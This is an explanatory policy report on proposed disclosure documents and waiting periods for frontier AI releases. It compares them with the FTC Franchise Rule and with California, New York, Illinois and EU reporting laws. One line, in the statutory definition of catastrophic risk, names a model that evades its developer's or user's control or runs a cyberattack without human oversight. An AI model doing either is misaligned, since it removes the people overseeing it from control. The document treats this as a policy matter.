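# Pre-deployment disclosure documents and waiting periods for frontier AI models

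## What would a disclosure document and a waiting period for AI models involve?

A disclosure rule for powerful AI models would require a company to deliver a document with contents set by law, then wait a fixed number of days before releasing a new model. No government office would check the document. The United States already regulates franchise sales in roughly this way. A company that sells franchises, such as a sandwich chain, must give each prospective buyer a document of 23 items at least 14 calendar days before the buyer signs or pays (PolicyRisk, *FTC Franchise Rule*). The company does not have to register the document with the federal government (Lieberstein, 2026).

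Frontier models are general-purpose AI models, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that are at or near the most capable level of their time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same definition. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers tend to use the amount of computing that went into training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

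The developer is the company that trains the model and decides when to release it to outsiders. Releases take two main forms. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Developers commonly also publish a system card, which reports on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) records that Anthropic published the card for Claude 3 on launch day, while OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the model. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted transparency laws for frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

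### The four parts

The scheme has four parts.

1. The law fixes the items. Every developer answers the same questions in the same order, and writes "none" or "not tested" where it has nothing to report.
2. The developer delivers the document before release.
3. The developer may not release the model until a set number of days has passed.
4. No government office checks whether the contents are true or sufficient. A clerk might send back a form with blank pages, but that tells nobody whether the filled pages are accurate.

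Lying in the disclosure document could still be unlawful. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would forbid a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in its report on a model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A court could therefore examine the document later, but the scheme gives no one the job of examining it before launch.

The main argument for leaving that job out is a lack of capacity. When the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, it found that most of what the regime would need did not exist yet: ways of measuring risk, definitions of thresholds, and institutions to do the assessing. A rule that requires only a document and a delay could start without them. But *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, argues that effective disclosure also requires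 an agency with the expertise to work out which information matters and to verify it. If so, leaving out the check would save money at the start but would not produce effective disclosure.

Fixing the items also involves a tradeoff. Schuett and colleagues point out that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles such as "systems should be safe", but that they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mainly with principles, under close oversight by regulators and third parties, and moving towards specific rules over time. A fixed form with no overseer would start with specific rules and lack the oversight they recommend, although they accept that some requirements could be rules from the outset.

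No published AI proposal appears to combine all four parts of the scheme. It assembles existing pieces, and the closest is the national registry proposed in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Developers would register a fixed list of facts about each qualifying model, including its size, training data, security and test results, before the public gets access. They would not need a licence. But the recommendations set no minimum time between registration and launch, so a developer could apparently do both on the same day. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) discusses whether disclosure should be due "n days or weeks" before deployment, but does not specify n. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would require a public report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so there might be no wait at all. The report would cover eleven items,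 from the languages the model supports to the results of every assessment of catastrophic risk.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), would also require developers to publish a specification of how their models should behave and a safety framework for the company. It does not include a waiting period before release either.

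Waiting periods before release appear separately, as part of government access to models. A June 2026 executive order includes a voluntary framework for developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and some companies pushed for 14, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

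| Existing piece | Fixed items | When due | Set wait | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franchise rule | 23 items | Before signing or payment | 14 calendar days | No federal registration |
| Registry of McKernon and colleagues | Yes | Before public deployment | None in the recommendations | No licence; fines for non-compliance |
| Obernolte's FRONTIER Act | 11 items per model | Before or at deployment | None | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
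| June 2026 executive order | Access to the model in place of a document | Before wider release, voluntarily | Up to 30 days | Government agencies |

The scheme is easy to confuse with licensing, government testing and auditing. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until an agency grants permission. In government testing, officials run their own experiments on the model itself. In an audit, an independent party compares the developer's records and conduct with a standard.

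Much of the debate in Washington has moved towards more checking. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would combine public reports on new models with regular reviews by outside evaluators, and would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses an imminent risk of extreme harm. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants minimum federal standards for every developer's safety framework. It also claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If accurate, this is far from a policy with a fixed disclosure form and a fixed waiting period.

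### One release, day by day

The following example is invented. A developer finishes a model that is much better than its predecessor at finding flaws in software. The company plans to offer the model through an app and publish the weights on the same day. The law requires a 14-day wait.

Before the waiting period starts, the developer stops changing the model, runs its last tests and completes a disclosure document, which a senior officer signs. The document describes what the model can do, which tests the company ran and which it skipped, and which safeguards the released version will have. The company's engineers may already have been using the model for weeks, and they can continue during the waiting period because it restricts only release.

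On day 0 the developer posts the document on a public website and files a copy with an agency. The agency records the date and has no further duties under the scheme.

Over the next three days, the first readers are probably journalists, outside evaluators and a few competitors. They cannot try the model, but they can compare the document with the previous model's, notice that an item is now marked "not tested", and ask why. An evaluator could learn much more if the developer offered access during the wait. A law could easily allow this, since the FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment already excludes access mainly for evaluation.

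By the end of the first week, affected organisations have had time to act. A hospital's security team reads the item on software flaws, brings forward its patching and schedules extra staff for launch week. A small company whose product runs on the developer's older model asks how long that model will stay available. Its insurer asks whether the company plans to switch models and, if so, whether its cover would still be adequate.

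On day 9, a university researcher points out that the developer tested its safeguards only in English. The developer tests other languages, finds a weakness in one safeguard and changes it. The change is material because the document no longer describes the model accurately, and the law needs a rule for such changes. It could require a new 14-day waiting period, or allow an amendment without extending the original one. In this example, the developer files an amendment and keeps its launch date.

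Suppose that by day 12 of the waiting period, an agency official has read the document, which is open to everyone, and is worried. She cannot stop the release under this scheme, but she can call the developer, warn banks and power companies, or use any powers another law gives her agency. The developer can also choose to delay the release.

The developer releases the model on day 14. Customers sign up, members of the public download the weights, and the dated document and its amendment stay in the archive. Eight months later, criminals use the model to break into a payroll firm. The firm's lawyer compares the archived document with internal test logs that a court has ordered the developer to produce.

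In this story, the law required the developer only to deliver the document and wait two weeks. Everyone else acted by choice. If nobody had opened the document, the two weeks would have passed without comment and the launch would still have taken place on the same day.

### Waiting periods and cooling-off periods

A waiting period postpones a commitment, whereas a cooling-off period lets someone cancel one already made, as when a householder has a few days to back out of a contract signed with a door-to-door salesman. Lawyers, including Lieberstein, sometimes call the delay before a franchise sale a "cooling off period", but strictly it is a waiting period.

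A cooling-off version of the AI scheme would let the developer launch on day 0 and give customers two weeks to change their minds. This at least makes sense for a hosted model, because customers can cancel for a refund and the developer can switch the model off for everybody if it proves dangerous. But for many purposes, customers are the wrong people to hold the right to cancel. The payroll firm in the example never bought anything from the developer, so it has nothing to cancel.

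Cancellation is almost meaningless once a model's weights are published. According to McKernon and colleagues, whoever runs a closed model can deny access until they have fixed a hazard, but an open model has no single point of access to close, and others may already have reproduced it. The copies sit on machines the developer does not control, and many of the people who downloaded them paid nothing and signed nothing beyond a licence. Neither a refund nor a court order against the developer retrieves those copies. Any time for second thoughts has to come before publication, so the scheme uses a waiting period.

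A waiting period can also apply to an event other than release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. The 14-day wait is as long as the franchise rule's, but it applies to work inside the company. A pre-release wait would not cover that work, and this gap may matter more over time. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

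### What the scheme could be for

A government could want such a scheme for at least four reasons, and they do not call for the same design.

The document could serve to inform buyers, as the franchise disclosure document does. A business about to build a product on a new model would learn the model's limits before committing to it. This works only if the buyer reads the document, or pays someone to read it, and has a real alternative to the model. The waiting period matters less for this purpose than it may seem, because a customer who signs up a year after launch has had a year to read the document.

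If the aim is instead to let outsiders prepare, like the hospital in the example, the length of the wait and the level of detail both matter. A security team learns very little from the phrase "improved cyber capabilities." Under the June 2026 executive order, Scientific American reports, the government and the companies are to select trusted partners, who will get early access to the models themselves to strengthen critical infrastructure. A public document offers less than early access, but anyone can read it, including attackers. Partly for this reason, Pistillo and Stix propose that developers send sensitive details to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests reveal them.

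A third reason is discipline, since a manager who must sign a page marked "not tested" may decide to run the test. This can work even if very few people read the document, as long as the developer expects one of them to be hostile. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) warned that companies may have stronger incentives to go back on transparency promises as models become more capable, because a delayed release then costs them more revenue. That is a good argument for making disclosure a legal requirement, but it also suggests that a compulsory wait would give developers a motive to describe a launch as something other than a release.

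Last, the document could serve as a record for later liability. McKernon and colleagues observe that in other industries registration is often the first step towards legal action, since it identifies who is answerable. Ball's draft similarly favors liability lawsuits over licensing, and it would let the Federal Trade Commission treat a breach of its publication duties as an unfair or deceptive practice. For this purpose, the document would have to be dated, signed and archived, but nobody would need to read it before something went wrong. A waiting period would also be unnecessary, since a developer that filed on launch day would leave the same evidence.

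## How does the franchise disclosure document work, and how far does the comparison hold?

The franchise disclosure document began as a response to fraud. In a franchise, the buyer (the franchisee) pays the owner of a brand (the franchisor) for the right to run a branch under its name for a set number of years. Fewer than 100 American companies used franchising in 1950, but it spread quickly in the 1960s, according to *Enforcement of the Franchise Rule* (2001), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held hearings on franchise sales in 1972, adopted the Franchise Rule in December 1978 and put it into effect in October 1979.

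The FTC's *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning Franchising and Business Opportunities* (2007) recounts the agency's finding that sellers often misstated what a franchise would cost, how well existing owners were doing and how sound the sellers' own finances were. The agency also found that sellers lured buyers with false or baseless earnings figures and failed to pay promised refunds.

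The FTC responded by requiring franchise sellers to disclose the material facts, on the theory that an informed investor can judge whether a deal is worth making. The federal rule does not regulate the terms of the contract, so a franchisor may offer terrible terms as long as it describes them accurately.

The 2007 amendment kept most of this approach. It moved "business opportunities", such as vending machine routes, into a separate rule, brought the federal document closer to the format that 15 states already used, and allowed electronic delivery. It also required franchisors to disclose matters that franchisees had complained about, including lawsuits that franchisors bring against their franchisees. Franchisors had to comply with the new version from July 2008.

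### From the first draft to the signature

The franchisor starts by filling in 23 items in a fixed order, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) sets out.

| Items | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The franchisor and its affiliates, its managers' work history, lawsuits, bankruptcies |
| 5–7 | Initial fees, other fees, estimated cost of opening |
| 8–11 | Required suppliers, the buyer's obligations, financing, and the help, advertising, computer systems and training involved |
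| 12–16 | Territory, trademarks, patents and copyrights, whether the owner must run the business in person, limits on what she may sell |
| 17–18 | Renewal, termination, transfer and disputes; payments to celebrities who promote the brand |
| 19–20 | Earnings claims; outlets and their owners |
| 21–23 | Financial statements, contracts, receipts |

The text must be in plain English, which the rule defines as language that someone unfamiliar with franchising could understand, written in short sentences, with everyday words and the active voice. The cover page must state in bold type that no government agency has verified the information. It also advises the buyer to show the document and the contract to a lawyer or accountant.

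The franchisor then delivers the document by hand, email or post, or sends directions for finding it online. The 14-day wait follows. When GAO examined the rule in 2001, the wait was ten business days, about the same length. During the wait, the buyer can visit branches, hire a lawyer, negotiate, or decide not to buy. She has not yet signed anything or paid the franchisor.

A shorter wait applies if the franchisor materially changes the contract on its own initiative. It must give the buyer the revised version at least seven calendar days before she signs it. eCFR's *Obligation to furnish documents*, the government's online text of the rule, still included both waiting periods in August 2026. The two periods can overlap. If the franchisor sends a revised contract on day 5, the seven days end on day 12 and the buyer can still sign on day 14. If it sends the revision on day 12, she has to wait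 until day 19. Changes that come out of negotiations the buyer started, such as a lower fee she asked for, do not trigger the seven-day wait.

The FTC requires no registration and does not review or approve franchise disclosure documents, though it can ask a franchisor for a copy, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Improve Education Efforts and Awareness of Complaint Process* (2023). Some states require registration or review before a sale.

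### Fees, earnings and a list of people to call

Three parts of the document show how it is supposed to protect a buyer, and where it can fail.

Items 5 to 7 cover fees and opening costs. Item 5 lists the buyer's payments to the franchisor before opening and the conditions for refunds. Item 6 is a table of all other fees, such as royalties, advertising, training and renewal, with the amount and due date of each. If a fee can rise, the franchisor must give the formula or the maximum increase. Item 7 estimates the total cost of opening, including premises, equipment, stock and funds for an initial period of at least three months or a reasonable period for the industry. If the franchisor does not know an amount, it gives a range based on its current experience.

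These tables let a buyer compare two franchises, and later check her invoices against what the franchisor told her. Some owners say the figures were wrong. The FTC's *Risks to Small Business Success in Franchising*, a 2024 staff report, summarises more than 2,200 public comments. One owner had read that building the premises would cost about $270,000 to $350,000, and ended up paying $535,000. Others complained of fees missing from the document. Many objected to changes in the operating manual, which franchisors can rewrite after the sale. The staff did not verify the comments, and people with grievances were probably more likely to write in. Still, FTC staff issued guidance in 2024 that a franchisor may be acting unfairly if it charges a new fee that it did not disclose and include in the contract.

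Item 19 covers how much money a buyer can expect to make, which is presumably what most buyers want to know. The franchisor may leave out earnings figures, but it must then print a set statement that it makes no claims about earnings and does not authorise its staff to make any. If it includes figures, it must have a reasonable basis and written evidence for them at the time. The definition of an earnings claim is broad enough to cover a salesman's casual remark that a typical branch makes a profit of $100,000 a year, so that figure belongs in item 19.

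Franchisees' representatives criticised the FTC for not making earnings data compulsory, but the 2007 amendment left it optional. A franchisor whose branches lose money can therefore withhold the figures, but a new franchisor with two branches does not have to publish an average that would mean very little. Figures that do appear can also mislead. One commenter told the FTC that a disclosure document indicated a profit margin of 41%, calculated from a different business model, while 81% of owners were making less than $2,500 a month or losing money.

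The third part is a list of contact details for current and former franchisees, which the franchisor must give the buyer under item 20. That item also includes tables on the number of outlets and on transfers between owners. The contact list is the closest the federal scheme comes to verification because, although the franchisor compiles it, the buyer can use it to get answers directly from owners. A buyer who doubts the fee table can phone five owners and ask what they pay, or ask a former owner why he left.

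However, a franchisor can discourage owners from answering a prospective buyer's questions. Some contracts contain confidentiality clauses that restrict what owners can tell buyers about their experience, and since 2007 franchisors have had to disclose their use of such clauses. Other contracts forbid owners to disparage the brand. In five of the nine discussion groups that GAO held with franchisees for its 2023 report, participants feared that their franchisor would retaliate if they spoke up. The FTC declared in 2024 that franchisors may not use these clauses to stop owners from talking to regulators, but that protection does not extend to talking to prospective buyers.

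### Remedies and enforcement

A franchisor that breaks the rule commits an unfair or deceptive practice under section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC can seek an order to stop the violation, public notice of it, cancellation of contracts, refunds and damages, as well as civil penalties for knowing violations. Only the FTC can enforce the rule, so a franchisee cannot sue under it. The franchisee may have a claim under a state's franchise, fraud or consumer protection law, but the contract may require arbitration or prohibit class actions.

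Disclaimers can weaken a fraud claim further. Item 17 covers integration clauses, which typically state that the written contract is the whole agreement and that earlier promises do not count. A seller may also ask the buyer to sign a statement that she did not rely on anything a salesperson told her. Fraud claims generally require the buyer to show that she relied on the false statement, so the seller can cite the signed statement as evidence that she did not.

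Franchisors can argue that disclaimers reveal careless sales claims before anyone signs, and protect them against promises that a buyer misremembers. Opponents can argue that the buyer who most needs protection is the one who believed the salesman and signed whatever he gave her. The rule forbids sellers to make buyers waive reliance on the disclosure document, so the dispute is mostly about promises made outside it. For example, one franchisee told the FTC that a seller had promised higher earnings than the document showed. An AI disclosure law would need a similar prohibition, or developers could try to disclaim their disclosure documents in their terms of service.

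Private parties cannot sue under the federal rule, so its deterrent effect depends heavily on the FTC, which has brought few franchise cases.

| Enforcer | Complaints | Investigations opened | Cases or actions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1990s | 288 (January 1993 to June 1999) | 59 (1993–1999), plus a few of the 164 it could not classify | 20 (1993–2000) | GAO, 2001 |
| FTC, under the amended rule | About 5,900 (2018–2022) | 11 (July 2008 to 2022) | 1 (July 2008 to 2022) | GAO, 2023 |
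| Five states | Not reported | Not reported | 196 (2019–2021) | GAO, 2023 |

Between 1993 and 2000, the FTC filed 162 franchise and business-opportunity cases, of which 20 involved franchises and 142 involved business opportunities. It filed 19 of the franchise cases before the end of 1996, by which time it had turned to business opportunities, where it saw far more fraud. It obtained some form of relief in all 162 cases. However, it had an average of only about 13 full-time staff for both areas combined in the late 1990s, and it told GAO that it could not pursue every complaint with merit.

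The only case under the amended rule was against Burgerim, a fast-food chain. In February 2022, the Department of Justice sued on the FTC's behalf, alleging that Burgerim had sold more than 1,500 franchises for $50,000 to $70,000 each while withholding information the rule requires. According to the complaint, a large majority of the buyers never opened a restaurant. According to the FTC staff report, the court banned the owner from selling franchises and entered a $43 million judgment against him, which it suspended. In January 2024, it entered a further judgment of about $56 million against the companies, which had defaulted.

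FTC officials gave GAO two reasons for the small number of cases. They said that franchising generated few complaints (the 5,900 were less than 1% of all complaints the agency received in those years) and that many of the problems arose after the sale, where the rule does not apply. The older data support the second reason. Of the 154 franchise complaints from the 1990s that were clear enough to classify, 96 were only about events after the sale, 13 only about disclosure before it, and 45 about both.

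The complaint count is a poor measure of how many franchisees have been wronged. It is inflated by complaints about other businesses, such as distributorships, and only 52 of the 125 complaints GAO sampled at random concerned franchising. But it also misses many grievances. In eight of GAO's nine discussion groups, participants said they had never complained to the FTC because they did not know they could. The menu on the FTC's complaints website, ReportFraud, did not mention franchises until September 2021. After the FTC added the word, complaints rose from an average of 46 a month to 227. Publicity about the Burgerim case may explain some of the increase, but the earlier count clearly left out many people with something to report.

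The state figures also suggest there were more violations to find. Of the 196 actions in five states over three years, 59 alleged that a franchisor had failed to provide the document at all, and 72 alleged that the document contained false statements or omitted material facts.

### Evidence on whether the rule works

The small number of federal cases could mean that most franchisors comply, or that the FTC rarely investigates. GAO said in 2023 that it had not evaluated the rule's effectiveness. The FTC concluded in 2007 that the rule was still useful, based on public comments and almost 30 years of enforcement experience. That evidence is a reasonable basis for keeping a rule, but it does not measure how much fraud the rule prevents. A proper test would compare buyers who received the document with similar buyers who did not.

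FTC staff analysed 66,291 franchise loans made between 2013 and 2023 and backed by the Small Business Administration, a federal agency. Franchise borrowers defaulted on 3.9% of their loans, compared with 3.5% for other small businesses, and the difference remained after the staff controlled for loan size, location, industry and date. These figures do not show whether the disclosure rule works, because they compare franchises with other small businesses and not with franchises sold without a disclosure document.

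In the same data, most franchise brands had default rates of 1% or less, but borrowers at Dickey's Barbecue Pit defaulted on 20% of their loans. Buyers would benefit greatly from a document that helped them tell such brands apart before signing, but the loan data don't show whether the franchise disclosure document did so.

### Comparing a franchise sale with a model release

The comparison works best for a business that builds a product on a hosted AI model. Like a franchisee, the business depends on a supplier that knows much more than it does and can later raise prices or change the product. It could use a standard table of fees and terms to compare developers. It also has reason to worry about changes after signing. Unilateral changes to operating manuals were the top concern in the FTC's 2024 summary of franchisees' comments, and a developer that changes its model in the month after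 launch could similarly make an accurate disclosure document out of date.

Even here, the waiting period is less useful. A franchisee needs time before signing because leaving can be very expensive. Some contracts require her to keep paying royalties for the rest of the term even if she closes the business. A company that pays for a hosted model by the month can usually cancel. It may have to rebuild its product around another model, which is costly, but it rarely owes ten years of payments for a model it no longer uses.

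The comparison is much weaker for people who are not customers. A franchise buyer reads the document, decides whether to buy, and bears most of the loss if she decides badly. The FTC's theory of the informed investor depends on one person doing all three. The managers of the payroll firm in the earlier example could have read the whole disclosure document, but they could not have declined the release and could only have prepared for it at their own expense.

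Franchises can also harm people who are not part of the sale. The FTC staff report cites research by Ji and Weil, who found that fast-food restaurants owned by franchisees broke minimum wage and overtime laws more often than comparable restaurants run by the franchisor. The workers do not receive the disclosure document, and a franchisor could comply with all 23 items without doing anything for them. For an AI model that can help people break into computer networks, those outside the sale could bear most of the harm.

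A public AI disclosure document would at least be available to people outside the sale, which is a real improvement on a document addressed to one buyer. But it would protect them only if reading it let them do something useful, such as patching a system or persuading the developer to delay. The franchise rule offers no evidence on this, because its readers can refuse to buy, a choice that bystanders to an AI release do not have.

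The waiting periods also work differently. Each franchise buyer gets her own 14 days, and if she declines, the franchisor loses only that sale. Two weeks may be enough for her and a lawyer to review a contract. An AI release has a single waiting period for everyone, and no recipient can stop the release by refusing. The franchise rule is no evidence that two weeks is the right length of time for a hospital to patch its systems or a researcher to examine the developer's tests, so a legislature would have to justify the number separately.

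Selling franchises one at a time also lets later buyers call earlier ones and learn from them. A newly released AI model has no previous owners to call, and millions of people may start using it on the same day. The nearest substitutes are outside evaluators with early access and customers of the developer's previous model. A list of evaluators in the disclosure document could work a little like the franchise contact list, provided their contracts left them free to talk.

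The seven-day rule for revised contracts is easier to borrow. In the earlier example, the developer changed a safeguard during the wait in response to a researcher's criticism. A law modelled on the franchise rule might require another seven days for material changes that the developer makes on its own initiative, but none for fixes that outsiders request, to avoid penalizing developers for responding to criticism. But this exception is safer in franchising, because the buyer who asks for a change is also the person who signs the revised contract. The researcher does not speak for everyone else exposed to the model, and a hurried fix could create a new weakness.

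Finally, some false statements would be harder to detect in an AI disclosure document. A franchisee who reads that her premises will cost $350,000 will learn the true figure when she gets the bill. Outsiders can test some of a developer's claims once a model is public, but they may never find out whether the company ran the internal tests it described. But an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch. The franchise industry's trade association estimated in 2001 that there were 1,500 franchise companies of the common type, whereas only a handful of developers train frontier models. An agency could read every AI disclosure document, even if the law did not require it to check them. It would still need a way to learn which ones were false, and the FTC has relied heavily on complaints from buyers who knew they had lost money and which company had sold them the franchise.

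## What must developers disclose before release now, and do they?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to document a new model around the time they release it. None of these laws makes the developer wait between disclosure and release. In the three states, a company may publish its report and launch its model at the same time. In the EU, it may sometimes send the full report three weeks after launch.

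California adopted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The two laws at first differed on definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned New York's with California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats as the third law in an apparently coordinated set. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

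California's law is in force. New York opened registration for developers in November 2026, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The EU regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and developers that do not sign it must show compliance by other means.

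| Law | Who must disclose | What | To whom | By when | Wait before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Seven basic items; developers with revenue above $500 million add risk summaries | The public | Before or at deployment | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | The public | Before or at deployment | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | The public | Before or at deployment | None |
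| EU Code, transparency chapter | Signatories with general-purpose models | Standard documentation form | Businesses building on the model; the EU's AI Office on request | Ready when the model goes on the market | None |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market, with some delays allowed | None |

### "Before, or concurrently with"

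The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The same phrase sets the timing in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, summarises California's rule as a duty to publish before deployment, but a report published at launch also complies. Publishing earlier brings a developer no legal benefit and gives its competitors advance notice of the release.

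The same laws set exact time limits elsewhere. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it has 24 hours in all three states. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version. But these are all deadlines for disclosure, and none requires a developer to wait after disclosing before it releases a model.

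A gap between publication and general release can still arise by accident. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. On a literal reading, giving the model to one outside customer counts. If a developer gives a new model to a dozen companies in March and to everyone else in April, it should publish the report in March, which gives the public a month to read it before the April release. The developer can avoid this gap by launching to everyone at once.

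The company might also describe the March programme as testing, since access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. Illinois adds research to that exception. The exception is useful because it lets outside evaluators examine a model before the report is due. But none of the three laws provides a way to determine the primary purpose when a company both tests a model and starts using it in its business.

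The duty to report also applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and developers have a lot of discretion over what counts as substantial. Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a company-wide document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. One of the framework's ten topics is how the developer decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A developer that updates its model every month could set the threshold so high that no single update reaches it, although critics could at least read the framework and object. Smaller developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what threshold they use.

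The published framework can be out of date when a model is released. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could apparently loosen a risk threshold, release a model under the new threshold, and publish the revised framework a few weeks later. Until then, anyone comparing the model's report with the published framework would be using the old version.

### What the state reports contain

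The seven basic items are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. They don't include what the model could do if someone misused it.

Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must report on risk. They add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their framework.

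The revenue test leaves a gap because a start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no sales could train the most capable model in the world and publish only the seven basic items. It would not have to add the risk summaries until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is reasonable, but the computing threshold already excludes nearly all small companies, and a company that can afford 10^26 operations can probably afford to summarise its safety tests.

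California's legislature accepted that smaller developers' models might also pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law applies to a company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Businesses that build on other companies' models have no duties under these definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company which only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York. If a payroll software company adds a hosted model to its product, its customers will have to find the developer's report themselves, which they can do only if they know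 which model the product uses.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits the reports further. In all three states, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
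- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

In the invented release described earlier, criminals used a model to break into a payroll firm. That attack falls outside the definition because the loss was too small. Even a $2 billion loss probably would not have qualified, because people were directing the model. The hospital in that example patched its software sooner because its security team had read about the model's ability to find software flaws. Under the state laws, it would have had no legal right to that information. A developer may choose to cover such attacks in its framework and its report. The California and Illinois laws encourage but do not require disclosure beyond the minimum, and New York's law has no such clause.

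The summaries also need only cover the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for. If the framework omits a test, the developer has no assessment to summarise and does not have to say that the test was not done. The franchise document is better in this respect, because a franchisor that leaves out earnings figures must say so.

The engrossed text of the Illinois bill requires frameworks only from 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Under Illinois law alone, a developer with no framework would therefore have no assessments to summarise during 2027. This matters little in practice, because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

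None of the states prescribes a form, so a developer can comply by putting the required information anywhere in a longer document, such as a system card. This saves work for companies that already publish long cards, but it makes reports harder to compare, since one developer may cover outside evaluators on page 3 and another on page 140. Illinois comes closest to a standard by requiring the risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", although the engrossed text does not specify the format.

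Developers may also redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore later recover passages that readers could not see at launch.

Nobody in the California government has a duty to check the transparency reports on new models, though the Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that compliance will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

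*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for later policy. In its account, developers design their own safety practices and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. Both this description and the advocacy group's may be fair, since an attorney general can investigate a suspicious statement even if it is nobody's job to look for one. But for the report on a new model, the statute is closer to the advocacy group's description. California therefore already has a public document that no official must check, but it lacks the scheme's fixed form and waiting period.

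Ziosi and her co-authors also write that California still needs stronger evaluation of models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possible automation of AI research. Their summary does not propose a waiting period between disclosure and release.

### Earlier notice to state officials

One rule in New York and Illinois resembles the franchise model more closely, because the developer must file before it acts. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement describes the company, not the model. It lists the developer's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The developer also pays a share of the cost of administering the law. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information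 materially changes or the model gets a new owner. A developer with a current statement can release new models without filing again.

New York's disclosure requirements could expand. The state's new office for frontier AI decides the form of the statement and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which seems to allow it to ask for more information, perhaps in a standard format. A compulsory waiting period would probably need another vote of the legislature, because the statute itself allows a developer to publish its report at the moment of deployment.

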